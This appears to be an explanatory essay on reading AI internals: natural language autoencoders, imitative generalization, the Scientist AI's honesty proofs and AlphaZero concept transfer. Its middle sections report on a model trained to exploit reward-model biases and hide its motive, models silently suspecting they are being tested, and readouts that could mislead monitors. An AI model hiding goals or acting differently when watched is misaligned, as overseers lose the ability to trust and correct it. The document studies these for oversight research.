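Reinforcement learning then improves the readouts. In the publicly released version, the verbalizer writes several readouts for each activation, and the reward for each is the negative of its reconstruction error. In the example, the rewards are −0.08 and −0.80, so training makes readouts like the first more likely. The reconstructor is trained on the new readouts at the same time. A penalty keeps the readouts close to the style the verbalizer learned from the summaries. After this phase, the share explained was between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

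### Why the text need not be readable or true

The loss compares only activations, so the words in between don't have to make sense. In early experiments without the summary phase, some verbalizers began producing garbled text while the share of variance explained went up. The summaries and the style penalty keep the readouts in ordinary English.

A readout in ordinary English can still mislead. Suppose a verbalizer always swapped the words "crowded" and "empty", and its reconstructor swapped them back before rebuilding the activation. The loss would be the same, but readers would believe the opposite of the truth. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that the loss is unchanged by any consistent exchange of one text for another that the reconstructor reverses. No reconstruction score, however high, can therefore guarantee what a reader will learn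 from a readout.

Readouts don't seem to depend much on such private codes. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased readouts, shuffled their bullet points or translated them into French, reconstruction got only slightly worse. Denamganaï also gave readouts to a reconstructor from a different autoencoder. It did as well as the verbalizer's own reconstructor for one of the two models tested and somewhat worse for the other.

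A readout can also be false without any code. Šekrst and Geld imagine one that describes a state as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The mention of "sorry" may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. The claim about softening bad news could then be false or missing without much effect on the score. They compare the readout to a witness's description of a suspect's clothes, which lets the police pick out the right person but doesn't establish what that person did.

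This happened in an experiment that Denamganaï cites. The researchers started one autoencoder with implausible readouts. After training, it explained 0.68 of the variance, almost as much as a standard one (0.70), but only 0.7% of its claims were plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard one.

### Rhymes, Russian replies and a hidden motive

Since the score can't show whether readouts are true, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked them in other ways. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The readout at the end of this line already mentioned a rabbit, as if the model had planned its rhyme. The researchers edited the readout, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation.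 When they scaled this difference up enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

The edit worked only about half the time and produced some odd lines, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Still, changing the supposed plan changed the poem, which is evidence of what Herrmann and Levinstein call use. But the edited text contained the word "mouse", so the edit may simply have made that word more likely.

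A second experiment avoided this problem. A user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the model's instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it nearly always gave an even number. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the readouts so that even numbers were "penalized" instead of "rewarded", the model gave odd numbers more often, which they take as evidence that the readout had captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the same edit would work if the activation held a copy of the instructions or a tendency towards even numbers. The behavior was also fragile, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce it on the public version of the model.

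The most practical result came from investigating why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. In one conversation, the readouts described the user as Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". This led them to suspect that someone had translated the questions in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

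They then tested whether readouts could help an auditor discover a hidden motive. Anthropic researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented academic paper. The paper listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. The Anthropic researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. The auditor, another language model, had to find the single motive behind the strange behavior.

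Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that auditors with readouts but no access to the training data succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts. Auditors without readouts succeeded in less than 3%, even with other tools for studying activations. The sparse autoencoder had a pattern for chocolate in recipes but none for the biases of reward models.

This is a clear improvement, though most audits still failed. The result also depended on which layer the activations came from. Readouts from a later layer often mentioned particular biases but never the idea of reward-model bias that connects them. The verbalizer also started as a copy of the model under audit, so it too had learned about the invented paper. Some mentions of the paper could have come from the verbalizer's memory rather than the activation, although an auditor might find them useful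 either way.

Anthropic also uses readouts to estimate how often a model suspects it is being tested without saying so. Signs of suspicion appeared in 16% of conversations in a test of destructive coding, where the model never voiced suspicion, and on 26% of problems in a popular programming test. They appeared in under 1% of ordinary conversations. The rates fell when researchers made the tests more realistic, as expected. But Šekrst and Geld note that the rates would also fall if the internal state being read only tracked how artificial a prompt looked. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves caution that a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model thinks there is a 20% chance it is being tested. They sampled only 50 positions in each conversation, and in a test of blackmail their readouts missed suspicions that the model had openly expressed.

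### Invented details

Readouts often contain false details. A readout for the carrot couplet included the quote "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt. Another, for a text about Korean historical records, included the name of a source that wasn't in the text. This is possibly because the verbalizer is a complete language model, so it can add details that usually go with the theme it detects. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

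Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared claims in readouts with the original texts and found patterns that help in deciding which claims to discount. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred at several nearby positions in the text were also more reliable. Deleting a true claim usually hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this effect was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. Deleting a false claim related to the topic also hurt reconstruction more than deleting an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld observe that this is what one would expect if reconstruction rewards closeness to the topic rather than truth.

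All these patterns concern claims about the text, which anyone can check. Nobody knows whether they also hold for claims about what the model was thinking, the claims an auditor most wants to rely on.

One remedy is to reward accuracy directly. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) had a language model judge the readouts during training, rewarding true claims and penalizing false ones. This made the readouts substantially more accurate when it was used only in a short final phase, but mostly made them vague when it was used throughout. For a notice about a Korean language program with Cornell gift cards as a prize, the ordinary readout named two wrong universities, while the readout trained with the judge throughout mentioned only a "likely university setting".

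### Tests since May 2026

In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced public access to readouts for two open models and asked researchers for reliable tests that are hard to game. Several groups have since published tests, with mixed results.

The most encouraging results come from Bazzani and Mossing. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to guess when a book was written, how old a blogger was or what an essay writer's native language was. For almost every one of 32 wordings of the question, the model guessed better from readouts of its own activations than from the text itself. The readouts apparently brought out knowledge that the model had but didn't use when asked. But after the first 100 of 500 rounds of training, the readouts became less informative about a book's period and about how the model solved math problems, even though reconstruction kept improving.

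Denamganaï tested whether readouts help people tell true accounts from false ones, using language models in place of people. Each test mixed one true account of a conversation with up to eight false ones that differed in one or two claims. On the scoring scale, 0% means the right readout helped no more than a readout from an unrelated conversation, and 100% means a perfect ranking. A judge given the readout scored 12% for one model and about 25% for the other. A judge given the conversation itself scored 92% to 100%. Readouts helped much more with recognizing which conversation an account described. Each readout came from a single position near the end of the conversation, so reading several positions might have revealed more.

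Facts about a conversation are easier to get by reading the conversation, so readouts would be more valuable if they revealed why a model gave an answer. To test whether they do, Denamganaï planted hints in multiple-choice questions and checked which answers changed without the hint. A simple probe could tell from the activations whether a hint had caused the answer, but the readouts never mentioned the hint. Bazzani and Mossing's readouts also got no better at showing a hint's influence after early training. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that their model's activations may hold little information about that influence. Denamganaï's probe found this information in the activations of two other models, but the readouts left it out.

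In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied mistakes that models make in ordinary use. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the output of a small piece of code in 26 of 30 tries. When the researchers renamed the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30. Another language model had to predict whether such changes would matter. Readouts, sparse autoencoders and activation oracles all failed to improve its predictions. The readouts usually mentioned both the cause and the behavior, but stated the link between them for only 0.6% of the changes that mattered.

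This result differs from the auditing result because the tasks are different. A motive that researchers have planted looks out of place in a readout, such as a mention of reward models in a conversation about omelettes. In the coding example, the cause was already in the prompt, so seeing "max" and "min" in a readout gave the predictor no new information.

Karvonen and colleagues also doubt that readouts are needed to come up with explanations. They described four behaviors from the original study to two older Claude models and asked for likely causes. For each behavior, the published cause was among a model's first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. For the Russian replies, Claude Opus 4.5 made the faulty training data its first guess in only three of ten attempts. Readouts can therefore still help researchers choose which explanation to check.

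### Using a readout

Together, these results support a cautious procedure. In a hypothetical example, a language model plans the hospital robot's routes, and one afternoon the robot avoids the east corridor for no obvious reason. An engineer reads the model's activations at the point where it chose the route and finds a reference to a school group gathering near the lifts.

She should treat this as a hypothesis. Before reading further, she could list the explanations that the behavior alone suggests, such as a wet floor or an old instruction to stay out. The readout is useful if it helps her choose between them.

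Next, she should read nearby positions, generate several readouts for each, and look for claims that recur. If "people gathering" keeps coming up but "school group" appears only once, she should keep the claim about a crowd and drop the one about a school. Where a claim appears also matters. In another Anthropic case, a calculator gave Opus 4.6 the answer 492, but the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The readouts referred to deception only at the reported answer and not before it, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone. The engineer should also check whatever claims she can against the robot's records. Šekrst and Geld recommend reporting the error rate for these checkable claims and assuming that claims about the model's thinking are wrong at least as often.

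She can't do this for every decision. The readout for each activation is about 500 tokens, or word-sized pieces of text, so covering a whole record of more than about ten thousand tokens is impractical. She may not need a new autoencoder after every small update to the robot. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that the autoencoders still work on lightly retrained versions of a model, with little loss of explained variance.

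The engineer then needs to confirm the claim with a method that doesn't depend on the readout. A probe fitted to past crowds could show whether the activations contain that information. She could also replay the afternoon with the sound of voices removed, much as the researchers replaced "vodka", or search the training data. Šekrst and Geld object that such confirmation is hardest to get for hidden goals and deception, where nobody knows the true answer. In those cases, she should record the claim as an unconfirmed hypothesis.

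Finally, she can intervene by changing "crowded" to "clear" in the readout and running both versions through the reconstructor. If the rebuilt activation hardly changes, the reconstruction score is no evidence for the claim about the crowd. If it does change, she can add the difference between the two rebuilt activations to the robot's activation, see whether the robot takes the corridor, and compare the result with that of a random change of the same size.

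Even if the robot takes the corridor, the activation might hold only a tendency to avoid it. So she should also give the robot a task where a crowd helps, such as handing out leaflets to visitors. If the robot believes the corridor is crowded, it should now go there, and changing "crowded" to "clear" should send it somewhere else.

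## Building an agent from hypotheses people can read and find plausible

A readout describes an already trained network, and the description may be wrong. Researchers could instead start with the description, by searching for a hypothesis that people can read, find plausible and use to make accurate predictions. They would then train an agent to make the same predictions as those people. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (Barnes, 2021) explains this method, which simplifies an idea from Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind ELK. A newer design, the Scientist AI, also reasons in readable statements, but a neural network estimates how probable they are.

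### Huskies on snow

In Barnes's example, some people want to label a set of dog photographs by breed. They are familiar with dogs but don't know the names of the breeds, and they have no guidebook. They do have another large set of photographs that is already labeled. Every husky in the labeled set is on snow, but some of the huskies in the unlabeled set are on grass.

Two hypotheses fit the labeled photographs equally well. One is that a husky is a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog. The other is that a picture shows a husky if its lower half has a lot of white pixels. An ordinary neural network may well learn the pixel rule and then misclassify huskies on grass. People would find that rule absurd, even if they had never heard of a husky. Their judgment reflects the human prior, which is how plausible people find a hypothesis before they see the data.

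If there were only a few hundred photographs, people could study them, work out the breeds and label the rest themselves. Imitative generalization is for cases where there is too much data for that, or where the pattern is too complicated to spot. People then need a hypothesis, z, that sums up what the labeled data can teach them. Here z is a written guide to the breeds. A person with the guide can judge each photograph without looking through the whole set.

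### Scoring a hypothesis

The best guide is the one with the highest score:

score(z) = log prior(z) + sum over labeled photographs of log P(correct label | photograph, z)

The first part is the human prior. The second part, the fit, measures how well people do when they take z as true and use it to label each photograph. The logarithm of a probability is never above 0, and a number closer to 0 means a higher probability. The scores in this table are invented:

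| Description of a husky | Prior | Fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large, fluffy, wolf-like dog | −5 | −10 | −15 |
| White pixels in the lower half of the picture | −20 | −10 | −30 |
| An animal with four legs and a tail | −3 | −40 | −43 |

If there are 20 photographs, a fit of −10 means that people give the correct label a probability of about 61% on a typical photograph, and a fit of −40 means about 14%. The last description is the most plausible of the three but almost useless, because it is true of every breed. The pixel rule is as useful as the first description, but people consider it about three million times less likely (a gap of 15 in natural logarithms).

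Even with the human prior, the pixel rule can end up with the better total. White pixels are easier to judge than likeness to a wolf, so people who use the pixel rule might give the correct label a probability of 67% instead of 61%. With 20 photographs, this would improve the rule's total by only 2. With 200, the fit would be −80 for the pixel rule and −100 for the wolf-like dog, giving the pixel rule the better total, −100 against −105. Strong evidence should overcome a prior, but this evidence is misleading because the labeled photographs never separate the breed from the background. Adding two photographs of huskies on grass would reverse the result if people using the pixel rule gave each a 1% chance of being a husky. The prior therefore reduces the need for varied data but doesn't remove it.

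### From a hypothesis to an agent

People can't rate every possible guide or try each one on every photograph, so Barnes trains neural networks to imitate their judgments.

| Network | Question whose human answers it imitates | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Prior model | How plausible is this guide? | Finding the best guide |
| Likelihood model | If this guide is true, how likely is this label for this labeled photograph? | Finding the best guide |
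| Final model | If the best guide is true, how likely is this label for this new photograph? | Labeling the second set |

A program uses the prior and likelihood models to search for a guide with a high score. When the program reaches new kinds of guide, people judge some of them and the researchers retrain both models. After the search, people use the best guide to label a random sample from the second set. The final model learns from their labels and labels the remaining photographs. People find it hard to give a probability for a whole guide, so Barnes suggests asking them which of two guides is more plausible.

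This helps because each network only has to handle cases like those it was trained on. People extend the concept from huskies on snow to huskies on grass. The final model's training sample includes both kinds, so the model doesn't have to extrapolate the concept of "husky" to an unfamiliar setting.

This makes the final model right on average, but it may still make rare mistakes. Suppose people check 1,000 of its answers and it then gives another 100,000. If it makes a disastrous mistake once in 10,000 answers, the check has about a 90% chance of finding none, but the model will make about ten such mistakes in the next 100,000. The method's proponents accept this and treat it as a separate problem. They argue that without something like imitative generalization, people might not even be able to tell which of the checked answers were mistakes.

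### Why people have to use the hypothesis themselves

A simpler method would be to train one network to give both a prediction and an explanation, rewarding correct predictions and penalizing explanations that sound suspicious. But nothing would force the explanation to match how the network made its prediction. The network could count white pixels and explain every answer by saying that the dog looks like a wolf. Its predictions would be right and its explanations would sound sensible on the labeled photographs, but it would fail on photographs taken on grass, and people could not have foreseen this from its explanations.

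In imitative generalization, people use the guide z to make predictions, and z scores well only if those predictions are accurate. People who read "wolf-like" in the guide look at the dog, and they will do the same when the dog is on grass. Anyone who reads the guide can therefore anticipate how the labels will extend to new cases.

The final model is still an ordinary neural network whose calculations nobody can read, but people can read the guide it should be following. They can test the model by comparing its answers with those of people who have the guide.

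### What the hypothesis could look like

A good z must contain everything useful that a neural network could learn from the data, in a form that people can understand and a computer can search. Barnes considers this the central difficulty and calls the method "more of a research proposal than an algorithm".

If z is text, it may be too long for anyone to read. In that case, two AI systems could debate what the text implies about a particular photograph and quote the relevant passages to a human judge. The search for z is also hard, because a program can adjust a network's numbers a little at a time but can't do this with words. People could suggest guides and revisions, and a model could learn to make similar suggestions.

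The other option is a neural network with written notes on what its parts do. For example, one neuron might be labeled as detecting dog ears and the final neuron as detecting huskies. Barnes imagines a blind person sorting the photographs. They would need instructions for calculating edges and shapes from individual pixels if they had only text, but if the network's parts were labeled "floppy ears" and "fluffy coat", they could use the results without knowing how each part works.

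The notes could be wrong. Someone could label a snow detector "husky detector", and it would work just as well on the labeled photographs. Barnes relies on the human prior to catch this. A person who saw that the "husky detector" responded to snow, and that the ears and coat made no difference, would find the note implausible. This works only if people can follow the connections between the parts. It also doesn't explain the parts themselves, so the one labeled "fluffy coat" might respond to something else.

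One proponent later came to think that to predict as well as an ordinary network, z would have to look much like that network's weights (its adjustable numbers). In that case, making z readable would be nearly as hard as understanding a trained network. The main difference would be that researchers could favor readable networks during the search instead of interpreting whichever one training produced.

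### Unspoken skill and joined claims

People often recognize a dog breed at a glance without being able to say how, and a few example pictures may teach this better than a page of description. Barnes suggests adding diagrams to the guide. Diagrams help with dogs because people are very good at recognizing things by sight, but it is much less clear what would help someone use a hypothesis about how proteins fold. Someone who has just read even a good guide may also do worse than someone who has practiced on the data for years. The final model imitates people using the guide, so it would have the same limits.

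A long hypothesis is also hard to rate as a whole. Suppose a guide makes 1,000 claims and people give each a probability of 99%. If the claims are independent, the chance that they are all true is about 0.004%. If they all follow from one theory, it could be close to 99%. On the table's scale, that is the difference between −10 and nearly 0, which is enough to change which guide scores best. People who read only a few pages at a time can't tell whether the claims are independent or follow from one theory.

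Proponents reply that people don't need to rate the whole guide, because the search only requires them to judge whether a change makes the guide more or less plausible. This is easier, but a change on one page can contradict a claim on another page that the reader hasn't seen. An AI assistant could look for such contradictions, but people would then depend on the assistant to find them.

### When the human prior is wrong

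People are bad at judging the plausibility of even fairly simple claims about the world, which is one reason they need science. Proponents answer that science mostly improves the other half of the score, by collecting data and measuring how well theories fit it. Scientists still need a prior to choose among the countless theories that fit any set of data. Proponents add that people can adopt a neural network's prior if they conclude that it is better than their own, so in theory the method should never do worse than the network.

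This reply holds only if people know when to defer, and those with a bad prior may also be bad judges of whose prior is better. Deferring also gives up part of what the method was meant to provide, because people who accept the pixel rule only because a network ranks it above the alternatives can read the rule but no longer find it plausible for reasons of their own.

A related objection is that requiring human acceptance may exclude true beliefs. Suppose the hospital robot predicts jams from lift waits, door openings and shift changes. The staff give this pattern a prior of −25, and the simpler idea that jams follow visiting hours a prior of −4. If predictions based on the pattern score 0.3 better each afternoon, the pattern will catch up after 70 afternoons. The human prior would delay this true belief but not exclude it. The method therefore selects for something closer to what people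 would accept after considering the evidence than to what they find plausible at first.

In other cases the delay never ends. When two hypotheses fit the data equally well, the choice between them depends only on the prior, and the less plausible one may be true. If a faulty camera app had labeled every picture with snow in it "husky", the pixel rule would be correct, but people would still reject it. A true hypothesis can also fail because people can't use it. If the robot's pattern involved forty interacting quantities, the staff would make poor predictions from it, so its fit would be poor even if it were accurate.

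An agent built this way may therefore know less than an ordinary network trained on the same data. That may be acceptable for a robot that only has to avoid crowds, but it is a serious drawback for a system that people want because it can discover things they wouldn't have thought of. Competing developers may be unwilling to accept it.

### Statements and claims in the Scientist AI

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that would answer questions about the world without having goals of its own. Its variables are statements in natural language, mathematics or code, each of which is either true or false. For example, "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" can be a variable. "Hello!" can't be one because it is neither true nor false, but "Yoshua said 'Hello!'" can.

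Before training, a program would sort the data into facts and claims. Measurements, the results of computations and proven statements would count as facts. Almost everything else would be recorded as someone's claim, with the source and date. For example, the Flat Earth Society claims on its website that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The data would record that the society said so in 2025, and whether the Earth is accelerating upward would be a separate variable with an unknown value.

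An ordinary language model learns to predict what people write, and may learn to do the same when someone asks it what is true. With this distinction, a user can ask about "someone claimed x" to find out what people say, or about "x" to find out whether x is true. If the design works, the answer to the second question would not be that of an evaluation simulator.

The system has two main parts. The predictor estimates how probable a statement is, given other statements. The explainer proposes intermediate statements that might help with this estimate, much as a proof sketch can make someone more confident in a theorem. When the data contain a claim that x, the explainer must include "x is true" among its proposals, so the predictor has to estimate the probability of x even if x never appears in the data as a fact.

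In an invented example, a porter writes that the floor of the hospital's east corridor is wet. Suppose that the floor is wet on 10% of days, and that the porter writes such a note on 60% of wet days and 5% of dry ones:

P(wet, given the note) = (0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.57

The note certainly exists, but the floor is only probably wet. Now suppose someone asks whether a delivery will be late. If deliveries are late 80% of the time when the floor is wet and 10% of the time when it is dry, the system can use the intermediate statement to work out the answer:

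P(late, given the note) = 0.57 × 0.8 + 0.43 × 0.1 ≈ 0.50

If a nurse writes a similar note after looking for herself, and her notes are as reliable as the porter's, the probability of a wet floor rises to 0.94. If she copied the porter's note, the probability stays at 0.57. A good explainer would therefore also propose the statement "the nurse copied the porter". There are too many possible intermediate statements to consider, so the system samples several small sets of them and averages the results.

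Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the Scientist AI a prior that favors hypotheses with short descriptions, whereas imitative generalization asks people how plausible they find each hypothesis. "White pixels in the lower half" is short, so this prior might favor the pixel rule if the system saw only the dog photographs. The system would need other evidence to reject the rule, such as the many texts that describe huskies as dogs. People could read a hypothesis and find it absurd without lowering its score. The system therefore wouldn't reject a true belief just because people find it implausible, but it also wouldn't check whether people would accept its beliefs.

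### What the proofs assume

The training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from the prior and a fixed set of data. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if it approximates this target, even when the target is wrong because the data are poor. They also forbid any training signal that depends on what happens after people receive an answer, so that training doesn't reward the predictor for influencing events.

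Their main theorem concerns the risk that training produces a dangerous predictor. In use, a guardrail withholds any answer that the predictor expects to increase the risk of some specified harm by too much. A predictor is dangerous if, even with this guardrail, using it would raise the risk above a chosen limit. At every step of training:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

To find R, one would group the possible untrained predictors by their distance from the target and take the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 100, the risk is at most one in ten million. If R is one in a thousand and C is 1,000, the formula gives a limit of 1, which doesn't constrain the risk.

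The proof is short once one assumes that C is finite. It is harder to show that C and R are small, which Bengio and colleagues argue for but do not prove. They expect C to be small because training never rewards a predictor for its effects on the world. They expect R to be small because serious harm usually takes many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot has to misjudge 100 critical messages for each of 100 users. If the mistakes were independent and each had a probability of 1%, the chance of all 10,000 would be 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

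Bengio and colleagues call this figure illustrative, and the theorem does not assume that mistakes are independent. Mistakes in a neural network are often related. A predictor with the single false belief that slow, gentle persuasion is harmless could make all 10,000 mistakes at once, so the number of mistakes alone doesn't show that such a predictor is rare. They acknowledge that such a systematic misunderstanding would be dangerous, but argue that it should still be rare. Researchers could disprove a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors, but failing to find them wouldn't prove it.

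The theorem also measures risk by the Bayesian posterior, not by what would really happen, so it doesn't cover dangers that the data don't reveal. It also doesn't show that the ideal predictor would be safe, which is a further assumption, since many answers that each pass the guardrail could add up to serious harm.

The accuracy results are conditional too, because they depend on the predictor's answers converging on the posterior for the questions people ask. Under this assumption, Bengio and colleagues prove that, with enough training, the predictor will rarely be much more confident than the posterior justifies. For instance, it will rarely give a probability above 95% when the posterior is below 90%.

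Much of the system exists only as a list of requirements. These include a training objective that only the exact posterior can satisfy perfectly, and data that reveal enough about how the world works. Bengio and colleagues give no finished method for sorting sources into facts and claims, and they leave experiments to future work.

Perhaps the most important assumption is that "x" will mean that x is true. When nearly all the data on a subject are claims, the predictor could learn to treat "x" as "well-informed people believe x". Bengio and colleagues reply that facts usually cause beliefs, so one fact can explain many claims, translations and measurements more simply than a separate explanation for each. This is persuasive for rainfall, which people can measure, but less so where nearly everyone shares the same mistake, because a variable for what people believe would then explain their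 claims better than the truth would. The proposed tests include asking about "x" and "someone claimed x" in otherwise identical questions, and checking that answers stay the same when the wording or language changes.

### Readable statements and the network beneath them

Readable statements don't make the predictor itself readable. The predictor is a neural network and can answer a question directly, without intermediate statements. In an earlier paper on the Scientist AI, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) expected the AI's theories to be readable but wrote that its intuitive answers to particular questions "will generally remain uninterpretable". They compare it to a physicist who knows the equations for flowing water but relies on intuition about water in daily life and may not be able to explain that intuition.

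When the system does use the explainer, the explainer's statements are more informative than an explanation added afterwards. The system uses the statements' probabilities to reach its final answer, as in the wet floor example, and training penalizes probabilities that are inconsistent with each other. If the statements are that the floor is probably dry and that only a wet floor would delay the robot, someone could notice that a predicted delay is inconsistent with them.

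The predictor could still hold beliefs that never appear in any statement. The 2026 paper acknowledges this and claims only a partial solution to ELK. It argues that a hidden belief would have to produce many coordinated errors to cause the kind of harm the theorem covers. This relies on the earlier argument that predictors with such errors are rare.

An engineer asking why the system predicts that the robot will be late could therefore read that the floor is probably wet and that wet floors cause delays. She could check the floor and see what the system would predict for a dry one. If she asked why the system gave the wet floor a probability of 0.57, it could produce further statements about the porter and his past notes. The same network would assign those statements their probabilities, so she would eventually have to test its estimates against what happened.

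## Teaching people concepts they lack

Sometimes familiar words can't express what an agent knows. The hospital robot predicts jams from a pattern in lift waits, door openings and shift changes that the staff have never noticed. Calling this pattern "busy" would lose most of what makes it useful, so the staff would have to learn the pattern itself. This works only if someone can find the concept inside the agent and people can learn it. The best-known attempt to do both used chess.

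### Finding a concept in AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search program uses both to explore how the game might continue. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath and colleagues, 2022) found that many human chess concepts could nevertheless be read from the network's activations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has but people lack.

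They assumed that when AlphaZero prefers one line of play to another, a concept may account for the choice. They represented each concept as a vector v, a list with one number for each activation in a layer of the network. To score how strongly a position shows the concept, a program multiplies each activation by its number in v and adds up the results. If z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations t moves into the preferred line and a rejected one, the task is to:

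minimize ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

The inequality requires the preferred line to show more of the concept at every step. For a concept the player wants to avoid, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the numbers in v, ignoring minus signs. Minimizing this sum tends to set most of the numbers to zero, so the concept depends on only a few activations. The problem is convex, so if no small change improves a solution, no other solution is better.

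Suppose a layer has three activations, and subtracting the rejected line from the preferred one gives (2, 1, 0) at the first step and (4, −1, 1) at the second. If the preferred line must score at least 1 point more at each step, the smallest vector is (0.5, 0, 0), which gives the last two activations no weight. Without this margin, a vector of zeros would satisfy the inequality. One layer Schut and colleagues used has 16,384 activations.

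The researchers chose layers in which AlphaZero's games produced more varied activations than grandmasters' games. In one layer, the activations from 17,184 positions in AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the same number of positions from grandmasters' games. AlphaZero's board positions were not more varied (728 directions, compared with 730 for the grandmasters'). The researchers also limited the search to positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, to find concepts it had learned late.

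### Keeping what is teachable and new

Many of the resulting vectors represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. To remove these, the researchers first tested whether another program could learn each concept. They collected positions that showed the concept and picked an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of them. They trained this "student" on the final version's moves in some of the positions and tested it on the rest. Students trained on positions showing the concept improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This step eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

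The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each vector from the main directions in the human games, and then from the same number of directions in AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions rebuilt it better no matter how many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. At these rates, about 24 of 1,000 candidates would pass the first filter, and 17 or 18 would pass both.

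The novelty filter can't prove that no person has the concept. It measures how AlphaZero's network represents human games, and a player may know an idea but rarely get the chance to use it. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that judging novelty is partly subjective, because any new chess idea will resemble some known ones.

The researchers then turned the surviving concepts into puzzles, each with a position and AlphaZero's continuation. In one puzzle, White's queen and rooks are attacking a weakened black king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook (Rxh5). AlphaZero retreats the queen to c1 (Qc1) so that it can move to the other side of the board. This takes pressure off the king and gives Black time to regroup, but the attack can't break through, and Qc1 is the only move that keeps an advantage.

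Schut and colleagues gave a fuller account in 2023, in which a grandmaster with limited time missed Qc1 and chose Rxh5, believing it was the only way to equalize. They suggest that people are inclined to keep playing on the side where they are already attacking, while AlphaZero changes plans more freely. They describe the concept roughly as piece maneuvers that span the board, but warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

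### What four grandmasters learned

The four participants were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, without any name or explanation for the concepts. Finally, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

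| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters went from 25% correct to 47%. (The published table gives the fourth grandmaster a gain of 6 percentage points, but 7 out of 15 is a gain of 9.) Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because given how many concepts rose and fell, it must be at least 0.32 across concepts. The gain is then less than three times its standard error, not seven, so it is probably not just luck, but the evidence is weaker than the reported figure suggests.

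It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. The student programs had a comparison group that practiced on random positions, but the grandmasters had none. Seeing AlphaZero's solutions may simply have encouraged them to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but think it less likely with players who routinely look for such moves. The puzzles used before and after the grandmasters saw the solutions may also have differed in difficulty. The researchers call the result a proof of concept, which seems right. It suggests that some people can plausibly learn some of a machine's concepts from examples alone, but gives little evidence of how many concepts are learnable or how well other people would do.

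One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in the first round for a concept about valuing space over material, but rejected its move in the last round because Black seemed able to keep an extra pawn. Others mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but played something else. Schut and colleagues suspect that the players fell back on familiar strategies instead of using what they had just learned.

### Machine-found strategies outside chess

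*AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites research reporting that Go players have also improved since AlphaGo's unconventional moves. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Communications* in 2026) studied such changes in a controlled experiment with 1,155 people. Participants made ten moves through a network of links that added or subtracted points. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points each, but people tend to avoid losses.

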